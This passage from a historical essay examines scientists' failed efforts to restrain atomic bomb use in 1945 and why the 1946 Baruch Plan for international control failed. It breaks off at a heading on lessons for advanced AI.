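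The Franck Report proposed instead exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations, the name then used for the countries allied against the Axis. America could then tell the world that it had the weapon but had not used it. The report didn't rule out bombing Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate a named area.

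If agreement looked hopeless, the Franck Report recommended that the United States neither use nor demonstrate the bomb for as long as possible, because revealing it would only start the arms race sooner. Other countries would have to work from guesses, without knowing that a bomb was feasible. The report predicted that in five or six years a new stage of production, using thorium and common uranium, would give the United States a substantial stockpile.

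### How well the argument holds up

The Franck Report argues against an early surprise atomic attack on Japan whether or not international control of nuclear weapons can work. Such an attack would spoil any chance of control, and if there were no such chance, it would still give away the American head start. But this argument leaves out the reason for using the bomb that mattered most to people in Washington, which was ending the war quickly. The report acknowledges that early use might save American lives, but says only that later losses might outweigh them, without estimating either number.

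The Franck Report also doubted that the first bombs could break Japan's will, partly because it expected them to be weak. It predicted that in ten years a bomb with 20 kilograms of material might equal 20,000 tons of TNT. Five weeks later, the Trinity test came close to that yield with about six kilograms of plutonium. Groves's report on the test, reproduced in part in Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, estimated the yield at more than 15,000 to 20,000 tons. Groves's rule that people should know only what their own jobs required had apparently kept the Chicago scientists from learning how good the Los Alamos design was. A more accurate figure would have weakened their military argument but strengthened their warning about an arms race.

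The fallback, keeping the bomb secret, was the weaker half of the report. It relied on the Soviets not knowing that a bomb worked, but Soviet spies were already inside the project. Even without spies, keeping the weapon secret through five years of peace would have been very hard after half a million people had worked on it. The Franck Report's summary conceded that leaks might start the arms race anyway, and that a secret programme would make other countries suspicious once they found out about it.

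### From Chicago to the committee

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Compton sent it to Stimson with a covering note, urging him to study it but raising doubts of his own. One, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, was that if the bomb were not used in the war, the world would have "no adequate warning" of what another war would be like. Szilard had made almost the same argument to Bush eighteen months earlier.

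Stimson may never have read the report, but he probably learned what was in it, since George Harrison, his assistant for the project, summarised its main arguments for him in a memorandum of 26 June. By then the committee had made its decision. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists, who could write or travel to Washington but never got a reaction.

The Scientific Panel answered on 16 June in its *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 1945). The panel's four members wrote that use of the bomb should improve international relations and that they had an obligation to help save American lives. They recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before it was used and inviting suggestions for cooperation. But they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end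 the war, and they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb created.

On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier advice. Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings Held at the White House* (1945) records the advice that the United States should use the bomb "at the earliest opportunity", without warning, on a dual target. Harrison noted that many of the scientists, whether or not they supported Franck, agreed with the committee that Truman should tell Stalin about the bomb before using it.

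Bard had represented the Navy at the committee's meetings, and on 27 June he put his disagreement in writing. He wanted Japan to have a "preliminary warning" two or three days before the bombing, so that the United States would keep its standing as a great humanitarian nation. Gar Alperovitz, a historian who thinks Truman had good alternatives to the bomb, cites evidence that Bard raised this with the President, who said he had already examined the question thoroughly. Bernstein points out that Bard later denied having such a meeting and that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

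### Would a demonstration have worked?

The four objections raised at the lunch on 31 May vary in strength, and they answer Lawrence's suggestion better than Franck's. The Japanese could have moved prisoners into the area or shot down the plane if the Americans had announced a target in Japanese territory, but not if the demonstration had been in an American desert or on an empty island. A dud in front of observers would have been embarrassing, but a dud over Japan would have given the enemy fissile material. After the plutonium design worked on 16 July, there was also much less reason to expect a dud.

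The shortage of bombs was a more serious problem. According to a telegram that Stimson showed Truman on 24 July, one plutonium bomb would be ready by about 6 August, a second by about 24 August and perhaps three in September. If the Americans had used the first for a demonstration, they would have had only their one uranium bomb for most of August. On 10 August Groves reported that the next plutonium bomb would be ready about a week early, so the delay would have been shorter than planners expected, but people were dying in the war every day.

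Many people also doubted that an explosion on empty ground would impress anyone in Tokyo. Government Executive's *The Federal Employees Who Singled Out Hiroshima for Atomic Destruction* (2015) reports one participant in the targeting discussions saying that even the crater would be "unimpressive", and that Groves shared his contempt for the "tender souls" who wanted a demonstration. Events in August support the doubt, if not the contempt. The Japanese government did not surrender when it lost Hiroshima. Emperor Hirohito intervened only after the Soviet Union had declared war as well, and he did not settle the matter until 14 August. The government was therefore unlikely to surrender after a demonstration alone.

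The Franck Report proposed a demonstration aimed mainly at the other Allies, above all the Soviet Union. It argued that a demonstration would make an international agreement to control nuclear weapons more likely, whereas the Scientific Panel considered whether one would end the war. Someone could agree with the Panel that a demonstration was unlikely to make Japan surrender and still favour one, if they thought an arms race was the greater danger.

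A demonstration probably would not have built any trust. Stalin's observers would have learned what he already knew, that the United States had a terrible weapon and had hidden it from its ally, and they might have taken the display as a threat. Burr quotes Martin Sherwin's observation that the Chicago scientists and Truman's advisers both assumed an atomic attack on Japan would shock the Russians. Byrnes hoped the shock would make them more accommodating, and Franck feared it would make them less so. A demonstration would probably have moved them in the same direction as an attack, but less. It would at least have killed no one, and the United States could still have bombed Japan a few weeks later.

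### The poll and the petition

On 12 July Farrington Daniels, a chemist who was helping to run the Met Lab, polled 150 of its scientists at Compton's request. They chose one of five statements about how the United States should use the new weapons, which are shortened here:

| Statement | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use them in the way that is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
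| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Give a public demonstration, but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep everything as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan", is ambiguous. It could mean bombing an uninhabited area, a naval base or a city, with the threat of more to follow. Compton told the Army that this answer matched his own preference. He had signed the Panel's reply a month before, so he must have thought a military demonstration could include an attack on a real target. On that reading, Hiroshima was the demonstration, and 61 per cent of the scientists had approved something like it. If the 69 who chose this answer meant an uninhabited area, 85 per cent had voted against what the government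 did. The poll does show that few of the scientists opposed any military use, and that even fewer chose secrecy, which was half of Franck's advice.

Szilard was meanwhile collecting signatures for a petition. His first draft opposed using the bomb in any circumstances, but he softened it to attract more signers. The 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), had 70 signers, including Szilard. They granted that atomic attacks might be effective, and said that Germany's defeat had removed the danger they had feared. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to consider his moral responsibilities first, including the precedent America would set for everyone else.

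Wigner took the petition to Oak Ridge, where it quickly found willing signers. Officers then stopped it from circulating, on the grounds that it revealed that a usable bomb existed. Teller was supposed to circulate it at Los Alamos. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) recounts that Oppenheimer told him scientists had no business applying that kind of political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed to have listened. A month earlier, Oppenheimer had signed a recommendation on the same subject for the Secretary of War. He evidently thought that giving advice the government had requested was different from petitioning it uninvited.

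Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and Nichols passed it to Groves, who kept it until August. Stimson's office then filed it, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Lists in the same archive file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials used these lists to retaliate against the signers.

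Truman might have thought he had met the petition's first condition. On 26 July the Potsdam Declaration set out terms for Japan's surrender, and the Japanese government did not accept them. But the declaration did not mention an atomic bomb or say whether the Emperor could stay. An earlier draft had promised that he could, but Byrnes opposed the promise. In his diary on 25 July, Truman called the declaration a warning and wrote that he was sure the Japanese would not surrender.

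### A decision that nobody quite made

The petitioners addressed Truman as the man with a "fateful decision" in his hands, but historians disagree about whether he made one. Groves and Stimson briefed him in April for no more than 45 minutes. Groves brought a 23-page report on the project, in which he wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers. According to Burr, Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris calls Truman's choice "a decision not to override previous plans". Alperovitz and Sherwin think he made a real choice between different kinds of diplomacy and warfare.

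Groves later told an interviewer that people imagined a formal paper in which the President ordered a particular place bombed after a particular date. "That is not the way it was done," he said. Officials approved the parts of the decision one at a time. The Target Committee recommended cities, the Interim Committee advised against a warning, and on 4 July the British gave the consent that the Quebec Agreement required. The Army completed its strike order on 25 July. At each step, officials could treat the question of whether to use the bomb as already settled. Bernstein and Norris seem closer to the truth, since no one at the meetings on record compared use with non-use at any length.

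Truman may not have fully understood what he was allowing. On 25 July he wrote in his diary that the target would be "a purely military one" and that the victims would be soldiers and sailors, not women and children. Many scholars think he was deceiving himself, but Wellerstein argues that he sincerely believed it because he had misunderstood a conversation with Stimson about Kyoto. Truman had little reason to lie in a private diary, though he could still have been deceiving himself. Wellerstein also doubts that Truman realised there would be two bombs in quick succession.

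Truman's clearest known intervention came after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On 10 August, when Groves reported that another bomb would soon be ready, Marshall wrote on the memorandum that it was not to be dropped without the President's express authority. That afternoon Truman told his Cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop, because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

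### Does advice need authority?

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis studied how Szilard, Bohr and other scientists tried and failed to influence atomic policy. They conclude that the only reliable way to affect decisions is to be the person who makes them, and that expertise, good arguments, a famous name and access to powerful people are not enough (quoted in Langosco 2022, *Linkpost*). Langosco is not fully convinced of this, but accepts the weaker claim that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they are dealing with.

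Szilard, Franck and Bard did not change the outcome in the summer of 1945, even though Szilard had expertise and reached Byrnes, Franck had a Nobel Prize and a careful argument, and Bard had a seat on the Interim Committee. Stimson, however, kept Kyoto off the target list although Groves regarded it as the best target, because Stimson was Groves's superior and could take the matter to Truman.

Advisers without authority had changed atomic policy before. Frisch and Peierls had done it in Britain as refugees, and Oliphant had helped to do it in Washington, where he had no standing. They were offering a weapon to governments at war, whereas Franck and Szilard were asking a government to hold back one it had already paid for. It is easier to advise officials to do something they already want to do. Studying mainly the scientists who asked for restraint therefore understates how much influence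 scientists' advice had.

The Palladium article, which comes out of the same research, contrasts Szilard with Bush, who understood Washington and got Roosevelt's approval for a new research organisation in under ten minutes. That supports Langosco's weaker claim. But knowing the institutions, and having run one of them, did not help Bush when he tried in 1944 to change policy on the Soviet Union, which Bohr also cared about. His memorandum did not reach Roosevelt either.

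It is also unclear whether scientists would have chosen differently if they had had the authority. The four on the Scientific Panel had more influence than any others, and they recommended using the bomb. Judging by the poll, many of the rest might have accepted its use after some kind of demonstration. If Truman had handed the decision to Oppenheimer, the United States would probably still have bombed Hiroshima. Burja and Lerangis's explanation fits Szilard's defeat better than it fits the decision as a whole.

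Timing and secrecy also help explain why the report failed. Franck and his colleagues finished it eleven days after the committee had recommended a surprise attack, so they were asking officials to reverse course. They could not go to Congress or the newspapers, and most people on the project did not know what they were building. Szilard still had no authority after the bomb became public in August, but he could now campaign in the press and in Washington against leaving atomic energy under military control. Congress put it under civilian control, and Groves was so annoyed by the law that he suspected Szilard of having written it.

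## The Baruch Plan and the failure of international control

While Congress was deciding who would run atomic energy inside the United States, the government also had to decide what to offer other countries. Most officials said they wanted international control, but the phrase covered several quite different arrangements:

- A ban on use. Countries promise not to use the weapon but may keep it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this for poison gas. It had no means of enforcement, though the major powers largely kept to it in the Second World War.
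- Inspection of national plants. Countries promise not to make bombs but run their own mines, factories and reactors, and international inspectors check that no material goes missing.
- International ownership. An international body owns and runs everything that could lead quickly to a bomb, and countries keep only the harmless activities.

In 1946 the United States proposed a version of international ownership, and the Soviet Union responded by proposing a ban on making or using atomic bombs. Neither side accepted the other's plan, and by the end of the year the negotiations had nearly failed.

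### From Stimson's memorandum to the United Nations

On 11 September 1945, ten days before he retired, Stimson sent Truman a memorandum on the bomb and the Soviet Union. In July he had wanted to use the American monopoly to change the Soviet state. Now he thought that negotiating with the bomb in hand would only make the Soviets more suspicious. He proposed that the United States consult Britain, then go directly to Moscow to offer a partnership in the peaceful uses of atomic energy and a mutual halt to work on bombs. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, describes this as an attempt to start international control without setting off an arms race. According to a historian quoted in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales 2026), an article from Los Alamos, Stimson also argued that nobody can hide a fact of nature, and that trying to hide it would encourage the Soviets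 to build a bomb in secret. Bohr had made much the same argument a year earlier, before the bomb existed.

Truman approached his wartime partners first. On 15 November he and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that they would share basic science with any country that did the same. They would hold back industrial details until there were enforceable safeguards, because those details could also be used to make bombs. They asked the United Nations to set up a commission that would work "by separate stages".

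Bush had worked out a possible step-by-step plan for Byrnes that month. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, it began with open exchange of science, moved on to inspection and gradual sharing of industrial knowledge, and ended with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses. Byrnes accepted a modified version. He had hoped the bomb would make Stalin more accommodating, but it was not helping him in negotiations.

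In December Byrnes took the idea to Moscow, where the Soviet government agreed to a commission. The Americans insisted that it work by stages. In exchange, the Soviets got a commission that answered on security matters to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members could veto a decision. The General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. The commission later divided largely over stages and the veto.

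### Why the consultants chose ownership

Byrnes now needed a policy for the commission to discuss. He appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, which included Bush, Conant and Groves. Acheson added a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government electricity company. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist on the board and had the most influence on its thinking. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, set out the board's plan. The consultants wrote that they had started from a commitment the United States had already made, to seek international control by all reasonable means.

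The Acheson-Lilienthal Report began with the problem that making fuel for a power station requires mostly the same steps as making material for a bomb. Inspectors at a national plant would therefore have to work out what its owners intended and watch every step from the mine onwards, since material could disappear at any of them.

Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* quotes the consultants' example of a reactor that produces both power and plutonium. The consultants thought that if a treaty let countries run such reactors but forbade them to put the plutonium in bombs, no inspection could give reasonable security against cheating. Each country would fear that its rivals were secretly making bombs, and this fear would give it a reason to make its own.

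The consultants also doubted that inspectors would be good enough. Inspectors would need to understand the technology as well as the people they checked, but few able scientists would want a career as policemen. The consultants expected large numbers of foreign inspectors to cause friction everywhere, and thought Americans would dislike the inspectors as much as anyone.

International ownership avoids having to judge a country's intentions. If only an international body may mine uranium, any country that opens a uranium mine has broken the rules, whatever it says the mine is for. The consultants called such a violation a "red light".

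But ownership would still require inspectors to look for hidden mines and factories. The consultants argued that a whole programme, from mine to bomb, would be too large to conceal. The Soviets did find out about the Manhattan Project, but through spies, so it only partly supports this argument. Conant and Groves thought the consultants had played down inspection too much, and the board softened some of the wording.

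### How the Atomic Development Authority would have worked

Under the plan, countries would hand over dangerous activities to an Atomic Development Authority and carry on the safe ones themselves, with its permission.

| Only the Authority | Countries, under licence |
|---|---|
| Mining uranium and thorium | Making radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry |
| Enriching uranium and separating plutonium from reactor fuel | Small research reactors, which would need about ten years to make enough plutonium for one bomb |
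| Running reactors designed to make plutonium | Power reactors using "denatured" fuel |
| Research on atomic explosives | Other research |

According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Authority's first purpose would be to bring the world's uranium and thorium under its complete control by owning or leasing the deposits. It would keep surveying for new deposits and do its own research, including on weapons, because an agency that fell behind might not recognise a new danger. The consultants expected this research to attract better scientists than police work would. Inspectors who could advise a country's engineers might also be more welcome.

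The Authority would have been a very large industrial enterprise. Nuclear Policy 101 notes that the consultants expected it to run about one kilowatt of its own plutonium-producing reactors to fuel each kilowatt of national reactor power. It would therefore have owned about half of the world's reactor capacity. It would have spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries so that no country would gain a great advantage if the system collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil.

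The consultants estimated that a country that seized an atomic plant would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. Wu quotes a member of the group who imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" sending soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff. The other member countries would then have about a year to go to war with him using ordinary weapons, and their bombers would hit the plant first. Lilienthal admitted that the plan offered only a warning and time to act on it, but he and Acheson thought absolute security was impossible.

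Summerscales calls the plan "trust-based", in contrast to Baruch's later version. That is fair with regard to penalties. But the consultants chose ownership because they thought promises and inspection were too weak, and their plan would have demanded more of a suspicious government than an inspection treaty would.

### The trouble with denaturing

The licensed power stations depended on "denaturing", which meant mixing the fuel with another isotope of the same element so that it would still work in a reactor but be hard to use in a bomb. Chemistry cannot separate isotopes, so a country that wanted to cheat would need an enrichment plant like those at Oak Ridge. Uranium-235 could be denatured with uranium-238, and plutonium-239 with plutonium-240, which tends to set off the chain reaction early.

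The report came out on 28 March 1946, and readers thought denaturing was a more complete solution than it was. Groves asked leading project scientists to review the claim. Their conclusions appeared in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April. In the text quoted by Nuclear Policy 101, the scientists wrote that denaturing would not always prevent a country from making bombs. Building separation plants and producing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but a country that already had such plants would need only months.

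Zaidi and Dafoe write that denaturing is not technically possible. That is too strong for uranium, since natural or slightly enriched uranium needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. The claim is mostly right for plutonium, because some of the scientists already knew of designs that might work despite plutonium-240, and tests in the late 1940s showed that they did.

The consultants also assumed that uranium was scarce enough to control at the mine. Few rich deposits were known, and the best was Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo. Fred Searls, a mining engineer on Baruch's team, doubted that anyone could manage all the sources. By the 1950s prospectors had found so much more uranium that owning every mine was no longer realistic. Both assumptions would have proved wrong within about ten years, even if every government had signed.

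### What Baruch changed

Truman named Bernard Baruch as the American representative on the UN commission on 18 March 1946. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised several presidents, and senators trusted him not to give anything away. He did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report, and Byrnes let him revise it. Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's board declined to work under him, partly because they wanted to be free to disagree in public.

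Baruch presented his plan on 14 June, telling the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He kept the Authority and most of its powers. His changes were these:

| Subject | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | None laid down; other countries would respond to a seizure as they saw fit, probably by war | "Immediate, swift, and sure" punishment for a list of violations |
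| Veto | Not discussed | No permanent member may veto a punishment |
| Mines | The Authority owns or leases them | The Authority has "dominion"; countries and companies may go on mining under its control |
| Power stations using denatured fuel | Safe enough to leave to countries | Allowed under licence, with a warning that the public overrated denaturing |
| End of American bomb production | Left to the President and to negotiation | After an effective control system, including penalties, is working |

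Baruch changed the order of stages less than people often suppose. Zaidi and Dafoe credit him with insisting on a survey of Soviet raw materials as the first step, but Wu shows that Lilienthal's board had already called such a survey essential, and that Acheson's committee had made the board add a section on stages. The board disliked adding the section because it feared that doing so would write distrust of the Soviets into the plan. Baruch kept the board's vague schedule and added a requirement that penalties be in place before the United States gave up its bombs.

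Baruch wanted penalties because he thought the consultants' plan gave too little warning. The consultants expected a year's warning, but he put it at three months to a year and thought later inventions might shorten it further. He had also wanted to propose abolishing all weapons, but Byrnes refused. When Baruch met the two groups that had prepared the report, they unanimously opposed penalties as unworkable.

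Baruch's demand that the permanent members give up their veto over punishments made the problem worse. The rule had little practical value. If a permanent member seized an atomic plant, the only serious punishment would be war against a great power, and a Security Council vote would hardly decide whether that war took place. The demand also contradicted American policy. The United States had insisted on the veto in 1945 because it would not let others send its soldiers to war, and in 1948 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee again opposed giving it up on the use of force.

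Baruch's team judged some other matters better than the consultants had. He was right to doubt denaturing, and Searls was right about the mines.

### Gromyko's reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered on 19 June by proposing a treaty that would ban the use and production of atomic weapons and require countries to destroy the ones they had. Countries would set up a system to check compliance only afterwards. In the table, "at the start" means soon after a treaty takes effect.

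| What each side gives up | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| American bombs | At a late stage, with no date | Within three months |
| American production of bombs | At a late stage, with no date | At the start |
| American atomic plants | Stage by stage, as the Authority is ready to take them over | Not specified |
| American knowledge | Enough for the talks before a treaty; the rest stage by stage | A committee arranges an exchange of scientific information |
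| Secrecy about Soviet uranium and industry | At the start, with the survey, and then by giving inspectors free access | Later, on terms for a committee to work out |
| The Soviet right to build a bomb | On a date set in the treaty, with inspection | At the start, with no inspection yet |
| The veto | Every permanent member gives it up on punishments | Nobody gives it up |

Gromyko's proposal at first left punishment to each country's own laws, with a committee to consider international sanctions. That would have been weak protection against a government that had ordered the violation. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe the Soviet government did not expect the United States to accept the proposal and made it mainly for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

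### Who goes first

Suppose each government cares only about whether the United States gives up its bombs and whether the Soviet Union opens itself to inspection. Each ranks the four outcomes in this order, from best to worst: only the other side concedes, both concede, neither concedes, only it concedes. In the table, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to the Soviet Union.

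| | Soviet Union opens up | Soviet Union stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| United States disarms | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| United States keeps its bombs | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union opens up first. The United States then gets 3 by keeping its bombs and only 2 by giving them up. A Soviet government that expects the United States to keep them refuses to open up, because opening up would get it 0 and refusing gets it 1. Under Gromyko's order, the United States disarms first. The Soviet Union would then do better by staying closed, so the United States refuses to disarm. Both plans lead to no agreement, which is worth 1 to each side, although each would get 2 if the Soviet Union opened up and the United States disarmed.

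The country that goes first needs a reason to trust the other. If it puts the probability that the other will keep its side of the bargain at *q*, going first is worth 2*q* on average, which is better than 1 only if *q* is above one half. In June 1946 neither government trusted the other that much. The Franck Report had warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make American promises harder to believe.

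Carrying out the bargain in stages can reduce the trust it requires. If the two sides divide it into *n* equal exchanges, a country cheated in the first one loses only 1/*n* instead of 1. It should go first if 2*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − 1/*n*) > 1, which simplifies to *q* > 1/(*n* + 1). With ten exchanges, the chance that the other side is honest need only be just over nine per cent. This assumes that a country that keeps its promise in the first exchange will keep the rest. A patient cheat could behave well until the last exchange, so the two sides still need some trust.

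The benefit of a staged agreement comes from each side giving something up at every stage, but Baruch's plan put most of the Soviet Union's concessions at the beginning and the largest American one at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have stopped partway through and lost very little.

Some of these concessions were also harder to take back than others. If the agreement broke down, the United States could build new bombs, since its scientists would still know how, but the Soviet Union could not make the locations of its mines and factories secret again. On the other hand, the Soviets were building a bomb, and an American government that disarmed first would have had no way of knowing this.

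The difference in size between the two armies made American officials even more cautious. The US Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946 and had about 1.4 million left by the end of June, while the Soviet Union kept a much larger force. Bush argued that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviets militarily superior. In July Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm.

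### Bikini and the vote

On 1 July 1946, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the US Navy exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old ships at Bikini, and on 25 July it exploded another underwater. The United States broke no promise by testing, since Baruch had offered to stop making bombs only once control was working. But it was strange to test the weapon while proposing to abolish it, and Wu thinks the tests may well have made the Soviets doubt American sincerity.

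In July Gromyko told a committee of the UN commission that the Soviet Union could not accept the American plan "either as a whole or in separate parts". He also said that inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty. The commission turned to a committee of scientists, who reported in the autumn that they had found no technical reason to think control impossible. They took no position on whether it was politically possible. The Soviet member added that the committee's information, most of which came from the United States, was limited and incomplete.

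At the end of December the commission approved a report based largely on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Baruch resigned soon afterwards. The report still had to go to the Security Council before an Authority could be created, but the Council could not agree and sent the subject back to the commission in March 1947.

The talks continued with little progress. In 1947 the Soviet Union accepted periodic inspection of declared plants, but not inspectors permanently stationed there, and it offered almost nothing on finding hidden plants. It also suggested that the Authority might take some decisions by majority vote. Wu, following the diplomat Bernhard Bechhoefer, faults Baruch for not exploring this suggestion, but Baruch had already resigned, so his successors deserve at least as much of the blame. The commission reported an impasse in May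 1948, and the General Assembly suspended its work in November 1949, three months after the Soviet test.

### Did Baruch's terms wreck the plan?

The simplest explanation for the failure is that Baruch ruined a reasonable plan written by Lilienthal's consultants. Summerscales leans toward this view, writing that the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the consultants' report but immediately rejected Baruch's version.

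The veto gave the Soviets an easy reason to object. Bechhoefer called it the wrong reason, because it let them argue about the United Nations Charter when the real disagreement was about control. But they also rejected international ownership, which Baruch had taken from the consultants. Gromyko called it "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said it would let the Authority interfere in a country's internal affairs. The consultants' original report would have had the Authority own more than Baruch's plan did, because it included the mines. If Baruch had dropped the penalties, the Soviets would probably still have refused, though their refusal would have looked worse.

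Inspection was just as hard for Stalin to accept. The historian Adam Ulam, whom Wu quotes, argued that the Soviet government was hiding how weak the war had left the country. Inspectors free to go anywhere would have discovered this, and a hostile power could have used their findings to choose targets. On the American side, McCloy even suggested that the plan might change Russia's closed society, until Acheson told him that it could not settle problems of that size. Whatever the Americans intended, Stalin had good reason to see the plan as a threat to his system.

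### Stalin's programme and the spies

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin's government set up a special committee under Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police, to build a bomb as fast as possible. Stimson had not yet written his memorandum, and Baruch's speech was ten months away, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused the Soviet programme, though they may have made continuing it easier to justify.

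In the table, failing to reach an agreement was worth less to the Soviet Union than a full exchange, but the Soviet bomb programme may have reversed that order. If Stalin expected to have his own bomb in a few years, failure meant a short period of danger followed by equality with the United States. He may have preferred that to any treaty that let foreigners inspect the country, in which case changing who went first would not have helped. His decision to build a bomb does not prove that he had this preference, because a government can start a weapons programme as insurance while hoping for an agreement. Together with Gromyko's replies, though, the decision makes it seem unlikely that Stalin was willing to trade the bomb away.

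Espionage helped speed up the Soviet programme. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and their first bomb was largely a copy of it. Holloway has estimated that without spies they might have had one in 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than they did. Soviet physicists still had to make the plutonium, and they were good at it. Kurchatov's team started the first Soviet reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946, within a week of the UN commission's vote. Wu, relying on what outsiders knew in 1972, wrongly dated it to late 1947.

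Soviet spying also affected the American side of the negotiations. Early in 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which made Congress even more protective of atomic secrets. That summer Congress passed a law forbidding the government to share industrial information on atomic energy with any country until Congress was satisfied with the safeguards. The law would have let an international agreement override it, but suspicious officials in Moscow were more likely to notice the restrictions.

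### How much the Americans wanted it

American officials were also less eager for an agreement than their speeches suggested. In *The Quick and the Dead*, Williams (2005) quotes Baruch saying that America could get what it wanted by insisting, because "we've got it and they haven't", an attitude that made sense only if the American monopoly on the bomb would last.

Bush and Conant had estimated that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb, and Groves had estimated twenty. Byrnes gave Baruch's team a view closer to Groves's, telling them he thought the Russians knew little about atomic energy. He cited Conant's trip to Moscow, where Conant had learned nothing about Soviet atomic work, but the same would have happened if the Soviet government had been hiding a bomb programme.

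In terms of the game, an American who expected a twenty-year monopoly valued the absence of an agreement at more than 1, and so had less reason to compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Stalin never accepted the plan, so we don't know whether the United States would have disarmed under it.

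### A failure with several causes

Meanwhile, relations between the two countries were getting worse. Between the appointment of Lilienthal's board and the publication of its report, the Soviet Union missed a deadline for withdrawing its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. A historian Wu cites suggests that Stalin might have admitted inspectors if the West had recognised Eastern Europe as his sphere of influence. Wu says nobody could prove or disprove this when she wrote. The suggestion also assumes that Stalin would have given up secrecy at home in return for influence his army already gave him.

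Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. That seems right, but the causes were not equally important. The strongest was probably Stalin's unwillingness to give up either his own bomb or his country's secrecy, since any effective plan would have required him to give up both. American reluctance to disarm was the next strongest, and might have been enough by itself, but the talks never got far enough to show whether it was. Baruch's penalties and his position on the veto had the least effect on the outcome, though they were more important in the argument over whom to blame.

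This ranking calls for caution for two reasons. Historians know much more about American discussions than Soviet ones, as Zaidi and Dafoe admit. And the United States never tried Stimson's direct approach, which might have shown what Stalin would accept. Oppenheimer later criticised the government for relying on the United Nations instead of dealing with the Soviet leaders at the highest level. He granted in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was "a most essential part of a true answer", but he did not think it fully explained the failure.

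Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the case for what it might teach about governing AI, also ask how such a radical plan got so far. Within eight months of Hiroshima, an official American report had proposed that the United States hand its atomic industry to an international body. Zaidi and Dafoe point to fear of the weapon, the recent experience of a terrible war, and the prestige of the scientists who supported control. They also find that support for control can be tenuous and that its supporters had different motives, some of them cynical. Much of the policy came from short-term aims and poor information, without any grand strategy. Baruch's appointment fits that description, since Truman chose him largely to reassure the Senate and so gave the negotiations to someone who disagreed with the plan's designers.

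### What survived

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy, and in 1957 it began work as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, but countries run their own plants, and the agency does not own the world's mines or reactors.

The consultants' distinction between safe and dangerous activities survived in a weaker form, and so did their idea that safeguards should give warning early enough for others to act. Inspectors now focus on accounting for nuclear material as it moves through plants, and Los Alamos trains them to use instruments that measure it without opening the containers. Satellites and air sampling later made it possible to watch some activities from a distance, which partly addressed the Soviet objection to foreigners on the ground.

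The agency relies on inspection of national plants, which Lilienthal's consultants said could not work by itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 even lets countries without nuclear weapons enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection. Summerscales notes that India and Pakistan received peaceful nuclear assistance and later built weapons, which is roughly what the consultants feared. Still, inspection has lasted much longer than they would have expected, partly because the task is easier than the one they had in mind. The treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their bombs.

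## What the episode implies about extra time before advanced AI

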